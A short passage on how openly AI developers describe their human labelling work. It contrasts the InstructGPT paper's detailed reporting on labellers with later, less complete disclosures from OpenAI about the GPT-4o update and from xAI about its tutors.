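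OpenAI's InstructGPT paper did much of what Casper and colleagues later proposed. Ouyang and colleagues published the screening tests, excerpts from the instructions, the level of agreement among labellers, and the results of a voluntary survey that 19 labellers answered. Later disclosures, including OpenAI's two posts on the GPT-4o update and what xAI has published about its tutors, have been less complete.
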